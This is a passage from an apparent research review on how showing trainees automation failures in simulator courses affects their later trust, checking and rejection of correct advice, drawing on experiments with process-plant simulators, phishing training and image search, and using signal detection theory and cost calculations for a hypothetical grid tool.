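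Reichenbach and colleagues estimate that about 20 correct diagnoses were needed to make up for the early failure. The figure is approximate because the students' last rating before the second failure came after only 15 correct diagnoses. By the formula above, 20 is about right for someone who expects an aid to be 95% reliable, so even this slow recovery may have been reasonable.

Students who had seen the early failure looked at 97.4% of the data needed to verify a correct diagnosis, compared with 92.0% among those who had not. They took no longer to decide. They were also less likely to follow the wrong diagnosis at the end:

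| Wrong diagnosis at the start? | Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Students who followed the final wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| No | 5 | 6 of 22 |
| No | 20 | 3 of 22 |
| Yes | 5 | 0 of 22 |
| Yes | 20 | 2 of 22 |

Overall, 20.4% of students who had not experienced an early failure followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 4.5% of those who had. The difference is statistically significant, but only eleven students made the error. The number of correct diagnoses beforehand had no detectable effect.

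Six of those eleven had not checked all the necessary data. The other five had, but four could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three, for example, remembered the nitrogen flow as normal when it had been much lower. An early failure might therefore help by making people pay attention to the readings as well as open them, but five cases are too few to tell.

In this experiment, lower trust went with better checking rather than disuse, and the extra checks took no measurable time. But the experimenters did not report how often students rejected correct diagnoses, so some disuse could have gone unnoticed.

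*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) appears to report the same experiment, with the same number of students and identical results, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. The later paper adds the caution that what happened over a few hours in the laboratory takes months or years at work.

### Expecting perfection

Some people lose more trust than others after the same error. Dzindolet and colleagues explained this with the perfect automation schema, a tendency to think of automation as infallible. *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* (2015) introduced a questionnaire that divides the schema into two parts. The first is high expectations, such as the belief that automated systems always make accurate decisions. The second is all-or-none thinking, measured with items such as "If an automated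 system makes an error, then it is broken."

Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) report in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* that all-or-none thinking significantly predicted loss of trust after errors. High expectations did not, although people who expect the most might seem likely to lose the most trust. The two were only weakly correlated.

A calculation shows how all-or-none thinking could have this effect. Suppose an operator believes that a tool is either sound, and right 99% of the time, or broken, and right half the time. The operator starts 90% sure that it is sound. A broken tool is fifty times as likely to make an error, so a single error reduces that confidence to about 15%. Six correct outputs would then restore it. An operator who reasoned this way would lose trust very quickly but also regain it quickly, unlike the students with the spacecraft.

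Telling people about a system's limits may reduce how much trust they lose when it fails. Kraus and colleagues (2019) ran two driving-simulator experiments in which a malfunction temporarily reduced trust in an automated car. In the second, drivers who had received fuller information about the system did not have this temporary drop in trust. The students in the spacecraft experiment also knew that their aid was imperfect, but their trust still fell. Specific information about what a system can't do may prepare people better than a general warning, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

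### Failures on easy tasks

In 2006 Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson published two experiments in which people searched for targets with an imperfect aid. The researchers varied whether the aid erred on easy or difficult trials, and found that errors on tasks people could easily do themselves undermined trust. *Learning From the Slips of Others* attributes this to the way an error stands out when the task is easy.

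People may also conclude that a tool that fails at an easy task must be even worse at a hard one. This inference is sensible for a human colleague but often wrong for software. A grid tool might misread a meter that any trainee could read and still forecast overloads better than an expert.

Yang and colleagues found weaker evidence of the same kind. When participants ended up with the wrong picture after a wrong recommendation, their trust fell by 5.0 points if their first choice had been right and by 4.2 points if it had been wrong. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.07).

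A much larger experiment found no clear effect on what people would pay to use a tool. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 US adults saw a generative AI tool attempt to draw ten diagrams. It made one, three or five errors, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of $0.50 each time it drew the right diagram. The experimenters drew a price at random, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid it and used the tool. Under this rule, a participant's best bid is exactly what the chance is worth to them.

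The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Participants bid $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, but the difference was not significant. Errors on easy diagrams did reduce people's general expectations of AI more. In an exploratory analysis, they also lowered bids among people who rarely read or watched anything about AI, but only after five errors.

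These bids look low for the better tool. A chance at $0.50 is worth $0.45 if the tool works 90% of the time and $0.25 if it works 50% of the time. The tool's value fell by 20 cents between those groups, but the bids fell by only 6 cents, so people undervalued the most reliable tool by the widest margin. Part of the gap might be because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may reasonably have expected less success than they had seen in the demonstration.

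The procedure resembles a simulator course in that people first watched the tool fail and later decided whether to use it, without learning how their own attempts had turned out. However, every participant saw at least one error. Without a group that saw none, the experiment can't show how much the first error reduced people's willingness to use the tool.

### Early and late failures

The "first failure effect" is the idea that the first failure people experience strongly influences how they treat the tool afterwards. Evidence on whether early failures damage trust more than later ones is contradictory, partly because researchers have measured trust in different ways.

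Suppose any failure lowers a person's trust by three points, and the person regains one point with each later task. If the failure comes early, the next three ratings are 3, 2 and 1 points below normal, a total of 6, and trust is back to normal by the end of the session. If it comes on the last task, the total is only 3, but trust is still 3 points below normal when the session ends. The two failures have the same effect on trust, but the early one looks worse if the losses are added up, and the late one looks worse on a questionnaire given at the end.

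Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) argue in *How Can I Trust You?* that such differences in method explain why two earlier studies reached opposite conclusions. Ebinger and colleagues instead compared trust just before and just after a failure. Forty drivers used an automated car in a simulator, and on their third drive the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds, either early or late in the drive. Trust fell by an average of 30.9% after an early failure and 34.6% after a late one, a difference that was not significant.

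With only 20 drivers in each group, the experiment could have missed a real difference of ten percentage points. The drivers had also completed two automated drives beforehand, so even the early failure was not their first impression of automation, although the experimenters told them that each drive used a different version of the system. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the timing of a failure within a session than about a trainee's first encounter with a tool.

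An operator can reasonably give more weight to a failure in their first encounter with a tool, because they have little other evidence of its reliability. If their belief that the tool is 98% reliable rests on the equivalent of ten outputs, one failure lowers the estimate to 89%. The same failure after a thousand outputs lowers it by only about 0.1 percentage points.

### The cause of an error and the harm it does

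People might forgive an error that anyone could have made more readily than a fault in the software. Short (2026), in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, examined this in two experiments with 208 and 163 participants. Participants used a snowfall forecast that was right 70% or 90% of the time to decide whether to close a school. The errors came from unpredictable weather in the first experiment and from the algorithm's miscalculations in the second.

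Whether the algorithm was at fault made no significant difference to people's trust during the trials or to how often they followed the forecast. Trust at the end was lower when the algorithm was at fault, but that result comes from comparing two separate experiments, which also differed in what people could learn from the accompanying weather data.

Participants in both experiments judged the error rate of the 70% forecast fairly well but overestimated that of the 90% forecast. They also made fewer correct decisions with the 90% forecast than they would have by always following it. This disuse of a reliable tool occurred even though the errors were neither dramatic nor unusually large. Every forecast error was two inches of snow, so the experiments could not show whether larger errors lead to more disuse.

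Yang and colleagues examined only one kind of harm, getting an answer wrong. Among participants whose first choice was right, a wrong recommendation lowered trust by 5.0 points if their final answer was wrong and by 3.7 if it was right. They interpret this as outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how things turned out. But the participants who ended up wrong had also given up a correct answer on the aid's advice, and they may have resented being misled as much as they minded the result.

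### A dramatic failure in the simulator

None of these experiments used a dramatic failure staged by an instructor, and none tested control-room operators, so the effect of such a failure on them can only be inferred. In one such scenario, the grid tool might identify a healthy transformer as faulty while a real fault elsewhere blacks out a simulated town. The outcome is bad, the error looks obvious, at least once the instructor has explained it, and the trainee may have little other experience of the tool. Each of these could make the failure weigh more. The measured effects of ease and outcome are small, but a blackout is probably more memorable than choosing the wrong picture.

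The trainee may also count the failure the instructor staged as if it had happened in service. A trainee who did so, after expecting the tool to be right 98% of the time, would need to see 49 correct outputs to return to that estimate.

The kind of failure matters too. About four in five of the grid tool's alarms are false, so a trainee should expect false alarms. Even if a trainee had seen only ten alarms, a staged false alarm would lower their estimate of the tool's precision from 19% to about 17%, still far above the 2% below which ignoring an alarm makes sense. But when the tool stays silent, it is wrong only about once in 3,900 cases. A trainee who knew this and counted a staged miss as a real one would need to see roughly 3,900 correct silences to return to their original estimate.

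After a dramatic miss, an operator is therefore more likely to recalculate line flows on nights when the tool gives no warning than to ignore its overload warnings. The operator could still ignore warnings if they came to distrust those too, particularly on a busy shift with no time to check.

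## Whether failure-heavy training teaches discrimination or general suspicion

Instructors show trainees a tool's failures so that they will recognise similar failures in service. Operators who catch more of the tool's errors after the course may have learned to tell wrong advisories from correct ones, or they may now reject more advisories of every kind, so the increase alone does not show that the course worked. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions based on uncertain evidence, separates these two explanations.

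### Two ways to catch more errors

Each advisory comes with evidence for or against it, such as a meter reading that doesn't fit. Wrong advisories usually come with more evidence of error than correct ones, but the amounts overlap. In the simplest version of the theory, the evidence of error follows two bell curves of equal width, one for correct advisories and one for wrong ones. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is d′ ("d-prime"), which measures discrimination. The criterion is how much evidence of error an operator requires before rejecting an advisory.

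Suppose an operator with a d′ of 1 takes one of two courses:

| Operator | Correct advisories rejected | Wrong advisories caught | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16% | 50% | 1 |
| After a course that improves discrimination | 16% | 84% | 2 |
| After a course that only lowers the criterion | 50% | 84% | 1 |

If the final exam contained only automation failures, the operator would score 84% after either course. Only the share of correct advisories that the operator rejects shows that one course taught skill and the other taught suspicion. The spacecraft study does not report that share, so its students could have learned either skill or suspicion from an early failure.

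To calculate d′ from an operator's decisions, let W be the share of wrong advisories that the operator rejects and R the share of correct ones. Then

d′ = z(W) − z(R),

where z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that z(84%) is about 1, z(50%) is 0 and z(16%) is about −1. The usual index of the criterion is c = −½[z(W) + z(R)]. It is positive for an operator who leans towards accepting advisories and negative for one who leans towards rejecting them. The course that only teaches suspicion moves c from 0.5 to −0.5.

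A person's criterion can move without a visible change in accuracy. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Participants who received recommendations from an AI system that was right 70% of the time needed less evidence to decide that a theme was present than those without AI, but the groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or d′. Participants who knew more about the task had a higher d′, but their knowledge had no effect on their criterion. Although the study used word puzzles and measured the criterion for finding themes rather than for rejecting advice, the result is a reason not to judge a course by trainees' overall accuracy.

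### The best criterion depends on rates and costs

The best criterion follows from how often the tool is wrong and what each mistake costs. An operator should reject an advisory when the evidence is sufficiently more likely to accompany a wrong advisory than a correct one:

Rejecting an advisory has a lower expected cost than accepting it when P(evidence | wrong) / P(evidence | correct) > [P(correct) / P(wrong)] × [cost of rejecting a correct advisory / cost of accepting a wrong one].

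The left side is the likelihood ratio. The rule restates the earlier cost threshold. For the grid tool's overload warnings, the right side is (95/398) × (980,000/20,000), or about 12.

Suppose the tool also diagnoses faults, and an operator judges its diagnoses with a d′ of 2. Both kinds of mistake are equally serious. Half the diagnoses on the course are wrong, so the right side of the rule equals 1 and the best criterion is midway between the two curves. With that criterion, the operator rejects about 16% of correct diagnoses and about 84% of wrong ones.

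In service, only 2% of the diagnoses are wrong, so the right side rises to 49 and the operator should require much stronger evidence before rejecting a diagnosis. The table compares the two criteria over 1,000 such diagnoses, of which 20 are wrong. Costs are in units of one rejected correct diagnosis.

| Criterion | Correct diagnoses rejected | Wrong diagnoses caught | Total cost if both mistakes cost 1 | Total cost if accepting a wrong diagnosis costs 49 |
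|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 0 | 20 | 980 |
| Suited to 2% failures and equal costs | about 2 | about 3 | about 18 | about 813 |
| Suited to 50% failures and equal costs | about 155 | about 17 | about 159 | about 311 |

If accepting a wrong output and rejecting a correct one are equally bad, an operator who keeps the criterion from the course does far worse than one who accepts everything. The first operator discriminates well and would have scored highly on the course, so a high d′ does not prevent disuse. Even the best criterion is only slightly better than accepting everything, because it catches so few of the rare errors.

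But if accepting a wrong diagnosis does 49 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, the right side of the rule is 49 × 1/49, or 1 again. The criterion from the failure-heavy course is then exactly right, even though the operator rejects about nine correct diagnoses for every wrong one caught. The more suspicious of the two criteria does less total harm once the ratio of harms passes about 11.5. Whether a course has made operators too suspicious therefore depends on the harm each kind of error does, not just on the gap between the training failure rate and the real one.

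For the grid tool's overload warnings, by contrast, ignoring a true warning costs 49 times as much as acting on a false one. If an operator with a d′ of 2 applied the criterion from the course and had no time to check the warnings, then out of 493 warnings the operator would ignore about 15 of the 95 true ones, at a cost of $14.8 million, and avoid about 335 needless redispatches, saving $6.7 million. Acting on every warning would have been about $8 million cheaper. The operator would make this mistake only after carrying over the course's equal costs as well as its failure rate, which could happen if the course marked every error the same.

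If operators can check doubtful diagnoses instead of rejecting them, catching 17 errors may justify 155 unnecessary checks. A training study should therefore record what operators do after they doubt an advisory.

A d′ of 2 is also generous. In the disagreements between people and AI that Berger and colleagues analysed, people's decisions give a d′ of only about 0.4, and explanations from the AI brought no clear overall improvement. An operator with a d′ that low who used the criterion suited to 50% failures would reject about 412 of the 980 correct diagnoses and catch about 12 of the 20 wrong ones. If both kinds of error are equally bad and the failure rate is 2%, such an operator should accept every diagnosis.

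### Training people on phishing emails

The closest test of whether people carry a criterion over from training used emails instead of advisories. Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues (2019) trained people to detect phishing emails, which are fraudulent messages made to look genuine. Phishing emails made up 25%, 50% or 75% of the training set, depending on the group, but only 20% of the emails in the tests before and after training.

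*Modeling Phishing Susceptibility as Decisions from Experience*, by Cranford, Singh and colleagues, describes an experiment in which participants trained on 40 emails, with feedback after each one. Each test had ten emails, two of them phishing, and participants did not learn whether their answers were right. In the final test, people who had seen more phishing during training caught more phishing emails, but they also wrongly flagged more genuine ones.

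Those two results could come from a lower criterion alone, and a later analysis supports this. *Does Penalty Help People Learn to Detect Phishing Emails?* (Singh, Aggarwal and Gonzalez, 2024) compared 296 people from the original experiment with 297 new participants who lost a point for each mistake. The share of phishing emails in training strongly affected how people's criterion changed between the tests (F = 49.03, p < 0.001) but had no detectable effect on the change in d′ (F = 1.26, p = 0.284).

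Each test included only two phishing emails, so a person could catch none, one or both, which makes the estimates of individual d′ very rough. Averaging over 593 people helps, but the study could still have missed a small benefit to discrimination. It found no further improvement in discrimination from showing people more phishing emails, which does not rule out that some people's discrimination improved.

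The penalties made no significant difference, but this does not show that people ignore the consequences of mistakes. Without penalties, a correct answer earned one point and a mistake earned nothing; with them, a mistake lost one point. Both versions treated missing a phishing email and flagging a genuine one as equally bad, so the best criterion for flagging an email was the same. A useful test would penalize one kind of mistake much more than the other.

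By the rule above, people taking the final test should have flagged an email only if the evidence was at least four times as likely to come from a phishing email as from a genuine one. If they had tuned their criterion to the training set instead, the required ratio would have been 3, 1 or one-third, depending on their group. Training with 25% phishing was therefore close to what the test required, and that group's criterion rose slightly. The criterion fell in the other two groups, which also became more overconfident in their answers, while the 25% group became less overconfident. If operators respond in the same way, those whose training has made them most suspicious may also be the least inclined to question their own refusals.

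### How memories of failures could produce suspicion

Cranford and colleagues built a computer model that reproduces this pattern from memory alone. The model stores each email with a label, "phishing" or "genuine". It classifies a new email by combining the labels of the stored ones, giving more weight to those that are closer to it in meaning. It does not look for known signs of fraud or calculate how common phishing is.

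The model started with five phishing and five genuine emails. After training, phishing emails made up 30%, 50% or 70% of its starting and training emails combined, depending on the group. The more phishing emails the model had stored, the more likely it was to classify a new email as phishing, whether the email was phishing or genuine. Over 2,980 runs, its answers closely matched those of the 298 people originally recruited, although it was somewhat more sensitive to the share of phishing in training.

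The close match does not prove that people decide this way. The modellers adjusted several settings to fit the task, and when they started the model with more genuine emails than phishing ones, it classified too many emails as genuine. But if the account is broadly right, operators could become suspicious without believing that the tool fails half the time. They would remember many failures when a new advisory resembled the ones on the course. An operator could then state the tool's real failure rate on a questionnaire and still reject too many advisories.

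### The same shift in other tasks

People who search images for rare targets also adjust their criterion to how often the targets appear. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on tasks such as searching baggage or medical scans. People required more evidence to report a target when targets were rare than when they appeared in about half the images. The average difference in criterion was very large, at 1.8 standard deviations, while the difference in d′ was small and not significant. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts in criterion, so the average may be too high.

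They also found that the shift was larger when people received feedback after every image, which matters for simulator courses because instructors often give feedback on each decision. Radiologists and security officers did not differ reliably from novices, so professional experience may not protect trainees from the effect of feedback on their criterion. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* supports both points, since with feedback, the share of cancerous blood cells shifted the criterion of experts as well as novices.

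Most of these comparisons measure people's criterion while they work at a given rate, but training also raises the question of what happens when the rate then changes. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, examined this with an app on which 803 people, many of them medical students, judged whether skin lesions were cancerous. Each block of 80 images contained either 20% or 50% cancers, with or without feedback. After a block with feedback, people were more willing to diagnose cancer in the next block if the first had contained 50% cancers, and less willing if it had contained 20%. Their d′ hardly changed. Blocks without feedback had no clear effect on the next one.

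The carry-over effects were modest, between 0.2 and 0.5 standard deviations. Medical students were better than the other groups at telling cancers from moles, but their criterion shifted in the same way. Wolfe suggests that the share of targets in training may affect people's criterion in later work, particularly if they get little feedback there. However, the second block was the same task in the same app, a much smaller change than moving from a simulator to a control room.

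Some researchers have produced this shift on purpose. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people searched long series of images with few targets and no feedback, interrupted by short bursts with many targets and feedback. The bursts kept people more willing to report targets in the long series, so a high target rate in training corrected a criterion that would otherwise be too strict. This may benefit baggage screening, where missing a weapon is far worse than opening a harmless bag.

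### What improves discrimination

Discrimination may depend more on what instructors explain than on how many failures they show. In *Cognitive elements of learning and discriminability in anti-phishing training*, Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) again used training sets with 25%, 50% or 75% phishing emails and tests with 20%. They also varied whether people were told only if their answer was right or received more detailed feedback. Detailed feedback made people better at telling phishing from genuine emails, while the share of phishing emails in training affected how readily people called an email phishing.

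A course that explained each failure well but included too many of them could therefore improve discrimination and increase suspicion at the same time. Its graduates would resemble the operator with a d′ of 2 who rejects 155 correct diagnoses in every 1,000. A higher d′ would show that the course had taught a skill, but it would not show the extra refusals.

People can even become better at spotting prohibited items without seeing any during training. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training* reports four experiments in which novices learned to recognise 14 categories of safe items. They then searched simulated baggage for prohibited items, and their discrimination improved. By analogy, operators might learn to notice wrong diagnoses by studying correct ones. The analogy is weaker for faults that operators cannot see on their instruments, because a wrong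 diagnosis may then look the same as a correct one.

### From emails to a single tool

In both the phishing experiments and failure-heavy training with advisories, people train on a set with too many bad items, learn after each decision whether they were right, and then face a set in which most items are good. The experiments therefore bear directly on whether a high failure rate in training can make people reject good items later. But the participants were online workers in the US who took the final test soon after training, and refusing a genuine email in an experiment has only minor consequences.

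Emails also come from many senders, whereas a control room's advisories may all come from one tool that operators know well. Operators may reasonably doubt a tool's next diagnosis after one wrong one, while a fraudulent email is little reason to distrust the next sender. Failures on a course could therefore cause more suspicion of a tool than of emails. But operators may also know the tool's service record and understand that an instructor chose the failures, which could reduce the effect. The phishing results cannot show which influence is stronger.

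An experiment on medical advice from AI comes closer to the case of a single tool, although it did not vary people's training. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 adults in the UK to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Participants gave an answer, saw an AI diagnosis and could then change their answer. Each person judged 60 patients with each of two AI models. One model had learned from equal numbers of cases of each disease. The other had learned from imbalanced classes, with dengue making up about 90% of cases, so it diagnosed dengue too often.

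The experimenters chose the patients so that both models were wrong exactly half the time. Even so, participants treated their advice very differently:

| Situation | Balanced model | Model trained mostly on dengue |
|---|---|---|
| Participant was wrong and the AI was right: switched to the correct answer | 55% | 12% |
| Participant was right and the AI was wrong: gave up the correct answer | 42% | 25% |

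Participants changed their answers less often both when the advice was correct and when it was wrong, as they would if they had simply become more suspicious. But the drop was much larger when the advice was correct. With the dengue-heavy model, participants were more likely to be misled by wrong advice than to benefit from correct advice, so their discrimination seems to have worsened too. Von Felten and colleagues suggest that people noticed the model's systematic error and some stopped following its advice altogether.

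Some of these refusals may have been sensible. The experimenters had told participants that dengue was very rare, with only six locally acquired cases in Europe. A participant who rejected a dengue diagnosis for that reason was using the base rate properly, even if the fictitious patient had dengue. The experiment also cannot show how people would treat a reliable tool, since both models were wrong half the time.

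The study also looked for base-rate neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to how common something is. As participants saw more cases from the dengue-heavy model, they became more likely to diagnose dengue themselves, even before they saw its advice. They rejected most of its correct advice but gradually picked up its error about how common the disease was.

A simulator course that repeats one kind of failure could teach operators to distrust one diagnosis while they still think well of the tool overall. If a grid tool wrongly diagnosed a fault in the same healthy transformer in scenario after scenario, operators might learn to reject that diagnosis without checking it, even when the transformer had really failed.

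## Experiments that put automation failures into operator training

The experiments closest to real operator training use simulated process plants. People learn to run the plant by hand, practise with an automated aid that sometimes fails, and then supervise the plant with the aid in a later session. Such an experiment can reveal disuse only if the aid is more reliable in the later session than in training, because otherwise the extra suspicion is justified. The experimenters must also record how often people reject correct advice, or how much effort they spend checking an aid that rarely needs checking.

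### Wrong diagnoses and missed faults

Two experiments published in 2008 used an earlier version of the spacecraft simulation in which Reichenbach and colleagues later tested the effect of one early failure. Five subsystems keep the cabin's atmosphere within limits until a valve leaks or jams, or a sensor breaks. An automated aid then raises an alarm and, as a separate function, displays a diagnosis with the steps for fixing the fault, which the operator carries out by hand. A repair takes 60 seconds and works only if the diagnosis is right. If the aid misses a fault or misdiagnoses it, the operator has to work out the problem from the readings.

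Bahner, Hueper and Manzey trained 24 participants to use a fault-diagnosis aid. Some saw the aid misdiagnose faults during training, while the others were only told it might fail. In the later session, those who had seen wrong diagnoses checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, though not always completely. When the aid eventually gave a wrong diagnosis, 21% of all participants followed it, according to the 2012 paper by Manzey and colleagues.

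In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) studied misses instead. They excluded one of their 24 engineering students for not following instructions. The students learned to find and repair faults by hand in a four-hour session. On another day they practised with the diagnostic aid for an hour, during which ten faults occurred. The experimenters told all the students that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. The aid detected and correctly diagnosed all ten faults for half the students, but missed two for the other half. The students had to record every fault they found, and the experimenters gave them feedback every 20 minutes so that they would know about the misses.

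The main session lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth, handled the next two correctly, missed the thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last.

| Behaviour in the main session | Students who were only warned | Students who saw two misses in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Did not notice the first missed fault in time | 80% | 18% |
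| Did not notice the second missed fault in time | 22% | 18% |
| Relevant readings opened to check a diagnosis | about 60% | about 60% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

Students who had seen the aid miss faults in training were much more likely to notice the first fault it missed after training. Two of these 11 students failed to notice it, compared with 8 of the 10 who had not seen misses. The groups were small, but chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference (p < 0.01).

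By the second miss, the groups hardly differed. The warned students had apparently learned from one miss in the main session what the others learned in training. But most of them had let the cabin reach a critical state before they learned it, which could be disastrous in a real plant. That risk is the best argument for showing operators some failures on a simulator.

The evidence on extra readings is weaker. The difference between the groups only just reached statistical significance, and students who noticed the first fault the automation missed had not opened significantly more readings beforehand than those who overlooked it. Perhaps training with misses helped students interpret the readings as well as open more of them.

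None of these results indicates disuse, but the experiment could hardly have detected it, because the aid failed about as often in training (2 of 10 faults, or 20%) as in the main session (3 of 14, or 21%). A student who expected the training failure rate to continue would have been well calibrated. Testing whether failures in training make people too suspicious would have required a main session in which the aid failed much less often.

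Bahner and colleagues would also have needed to count how often students rejected correct diagnoses. Each student received 11, about 250 in total, but the researchers did not report whether anyone rejected one.

### Distrust that stays with the function that failed

Students who had seen the aid miss faults watched the plant more closely while the aid was silent, but they did not check its diagnoses more than other students did. In the experiment on wrong diagnoses, participants checked diagnoses more, but an exploratory analysis found no extra checking while the aid was silent. Bahner and colleagues conclude that a failure in one function need not make operators doubt the whole tool, which fits Lee and See's recommendation that trust have high functional specificity.

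If this holds in control rooms, it limits the harm from training with many automation failures. A grid operator who saw the tool report faults in healthy transformers during training would double-check its diagnoses but still respond to its overload warnings.

However, Muir and Moray found in 1996 that distrust did spread between functions of a simulated plant, a conflict that Bahner and colleagues acknowledge. With only 11 or 12 students in each group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large. Bahner and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate increase in how much students checked the diagnoses. They also measured behaviour rather than trust, so the students might have trusted the diagnoses less without checking them more.

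The same specificity leaves operators unprepared for failures that the course did not include. About three-quarters of the students followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, whether or not they had seen misses in training. Most of those who followed it had not opened all the relevant readings, but about a fifth had. Students who rejected the wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings when checking earlier diagnoses, while those who followed it had opened 49%.

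Something other than training with wrong diagnoses must explain much of the gap between this 74% and the 21% in the other experiment. The 21% was five of 24 participants. Even if all five had been in the group that saw no failures, they would have made up only about 42% of that group, assuming the groups were equal in size.

In a later experiment, 45 people trained for three and a half hours on a simulated process plant. Each used an aid that was always right, one that detected faults but misdiagnosed them, or one that missed faults. A week later they supervised the plant for three hours with an aid that both missed and misdiagnosed faults. Those who had trained with the aid that missed faults were very prone to accept a wrong diagnosis.

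If an aid misses some faults during training but correctly explains each one it finds, trainees may reasonably learn to trust its diagnoses. Such training therefore risks misuse of the diagnoses rather than disuse. But in the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, students who had seen misses were no more likely than the others to follow the wrong diagnosis. It is therefore unclear whether training with misses makes people trust diagnoses more or only fails to make them suspicious.

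The three types of training also left people with different levels of trust in the aid, but these differences disappeared during the test, once everyone had seen the same failures. Some distrust was deserved because the aid did fail in the test, and the main findings concern people accepting wrong advice rather than rejecting correct advice.

### More checking, less trust and rejected advice

A course that shows failures could make operators check the tool more, say that they trust it less, or reject more of its correct advice. Only the last of these is clearly disuse of an advisory. The experiments provide much more evidence about the other two:

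| Possible effect of seeing failures | Evidence from the simulated plants |
|---|---|
| More checking | Both 2008 experiments found more checking of the function that had failed. |
| Lower stated trust | Trust differed between training groups in the experiment with a week's delay, but the differences disappeared during the test. |
| More rejection of correct advice | None of the experiments reported such an effect as a main finding. |

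More checking may even prevent rejection, because operators usually accept a correct diagnosis when they find that the readings support it. Rejection becomes more likely when the check is ambiguous or there is no time for one. These conditions are rare in the spacecraft simulation because its readings are accurate and a few clicks away. Manzey and colleagues describe a later version of the simulation in which two to four readings were enough to verify most diagnoses, but power grid operators can seldom confirm a diagnosis so easily.

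Researchers are still testing whether people's stated trust is linked to their decisions. One hypothesis in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), a paper on AI advice, is that people who report low trust after one problem will disregard more correct recommendations on the next. The paper also notes that earlier studies looked for a link between people's general propensity to trust and their use of AI advice, and did not find one. If the same is true of operators, a personality questionnaire given before a course would not identify those whom the course will make too suspicious.

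The gap in the evidence reflects the researchers' aim of reducing misuse. They counted training as a success when it led people to check more and follow wrong advice less often. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) also focuses on people who monitor automation too little or follow its mistakes. It concludes that the tendency to follow imperfect aids into error "cannot be prevented by training or instructions", even among experts.

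That conclusion is compatible with the results on misses if "prevented" means eliminated. Training with misses greatly reduced the share of students who overlooked the first fault the automation missed, but 18% still did so. The review is also a reminder that instructors have a problem to solve. Many of the students who saw misses in training misused the automation on the last fault, and a course that made them somewhat more suspicious of its diagnoses would have helped them.

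### What extra checking costs

An operator who accepts every correct advisory can still waste effort by checking too much. In the experiment on misses, Bahner and colleagues counted the readings students opened in the two minutes before each of the first nine faults. Students who had seen the aid fail in training opened 4.6 more readings a minute than the others. If that difference lasted all 100 minutes, it came to about 460 extra readings per student.

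The students who had seen misses took more readings but overlooked fewer faults. The share who overlooked the fault was 62 percentage points lower at the aid's first miss and 4 points lower at the second. Together, these differences amount to about two-thirds of a fault per student, or one more fault caught for roughly every 700 extra readings. If the aid had missed faults a hundred times less often and the students had checked it just as much, each additional fault caught would have taken about 70,000 extra readings. These figures assume that the students caught the faults because of the extra readings, which the experiment did not establish.

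Bahner and colleagues gave their students the same kinds of side task that Reichenbach and colleagues used later, but did not report how well the students did on them, so the experiment cannot show whether the extra checking harmed the rest of their work. In the later experiment, an early failure increased checking without measurably slowing decisions, so some extra checking may do little harm.

Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), in *Operators׳ adaptation to imperfect automation*, compared people who monitored a system by hand with people helped by an alarm system that sometimes missed problems. The alarm system was about 69%, 75%, 88% or 94% reliable, depending on the group. All four groups benefited from it, but the group with the least reliable system put in more attentional effort and did relatively worse on another task.

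Those people had good reason to watch closely, because their alarm system often missed problems. Operators trained to expect misses from a dependable tool would lose about as much by watching closely, but would catch far fewer problems.

With the invented grid tool, a check costs $1,000 and an ignored overload costs $980,000. About one in 3,900 of the tool's silences misses an overload, so checking during a silence prevents an expected loss of about $250 (980,000/3,900). Each of these checks therefore wastes about $750.

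Suppose a course shows the tool missing two overloads in ten, as in Bahner and colleagues' training, when it really misses one in twenty. An operator who believes the course's miss rate, but knows how rare overloads are, will expect the tool's silence to be wrong about once in 976 cases. Each check will then seem to prevent a loss of about $1,004 on average, just enough to justify its cost. If the tool examines the line every five minutes, an operator who checks every silence will waste about $108,000 in a 12-hour shift.

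This is disuse, yet the operator may still respond to every alarm, so a study that recorded only those responses would not detect it. A fourfold error in the estimated miss rate is enough to cause this disuse, whereas an operator would have to underestimate the tool's precision almost tenfold before ignoring its warnings at these costs.

The result depends heavily on the cost of a check. If glancing at a second meter costs the equivalent of $10, checking whenever the tool is silent is worthwhile even at the tool's true miss rate. Researchers running a training study therefore need to measure the time and attention that checks take, as well as their number, before concluding that operators check too often.

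### Experiments that varied the number of failures

Both 2008 experiments compared people who had seen some failures with people who had seen none, so they cannot show how many failures are too many. Even if two misses in ten improve monitoring without causing disuse, five in ten might cause disuse.

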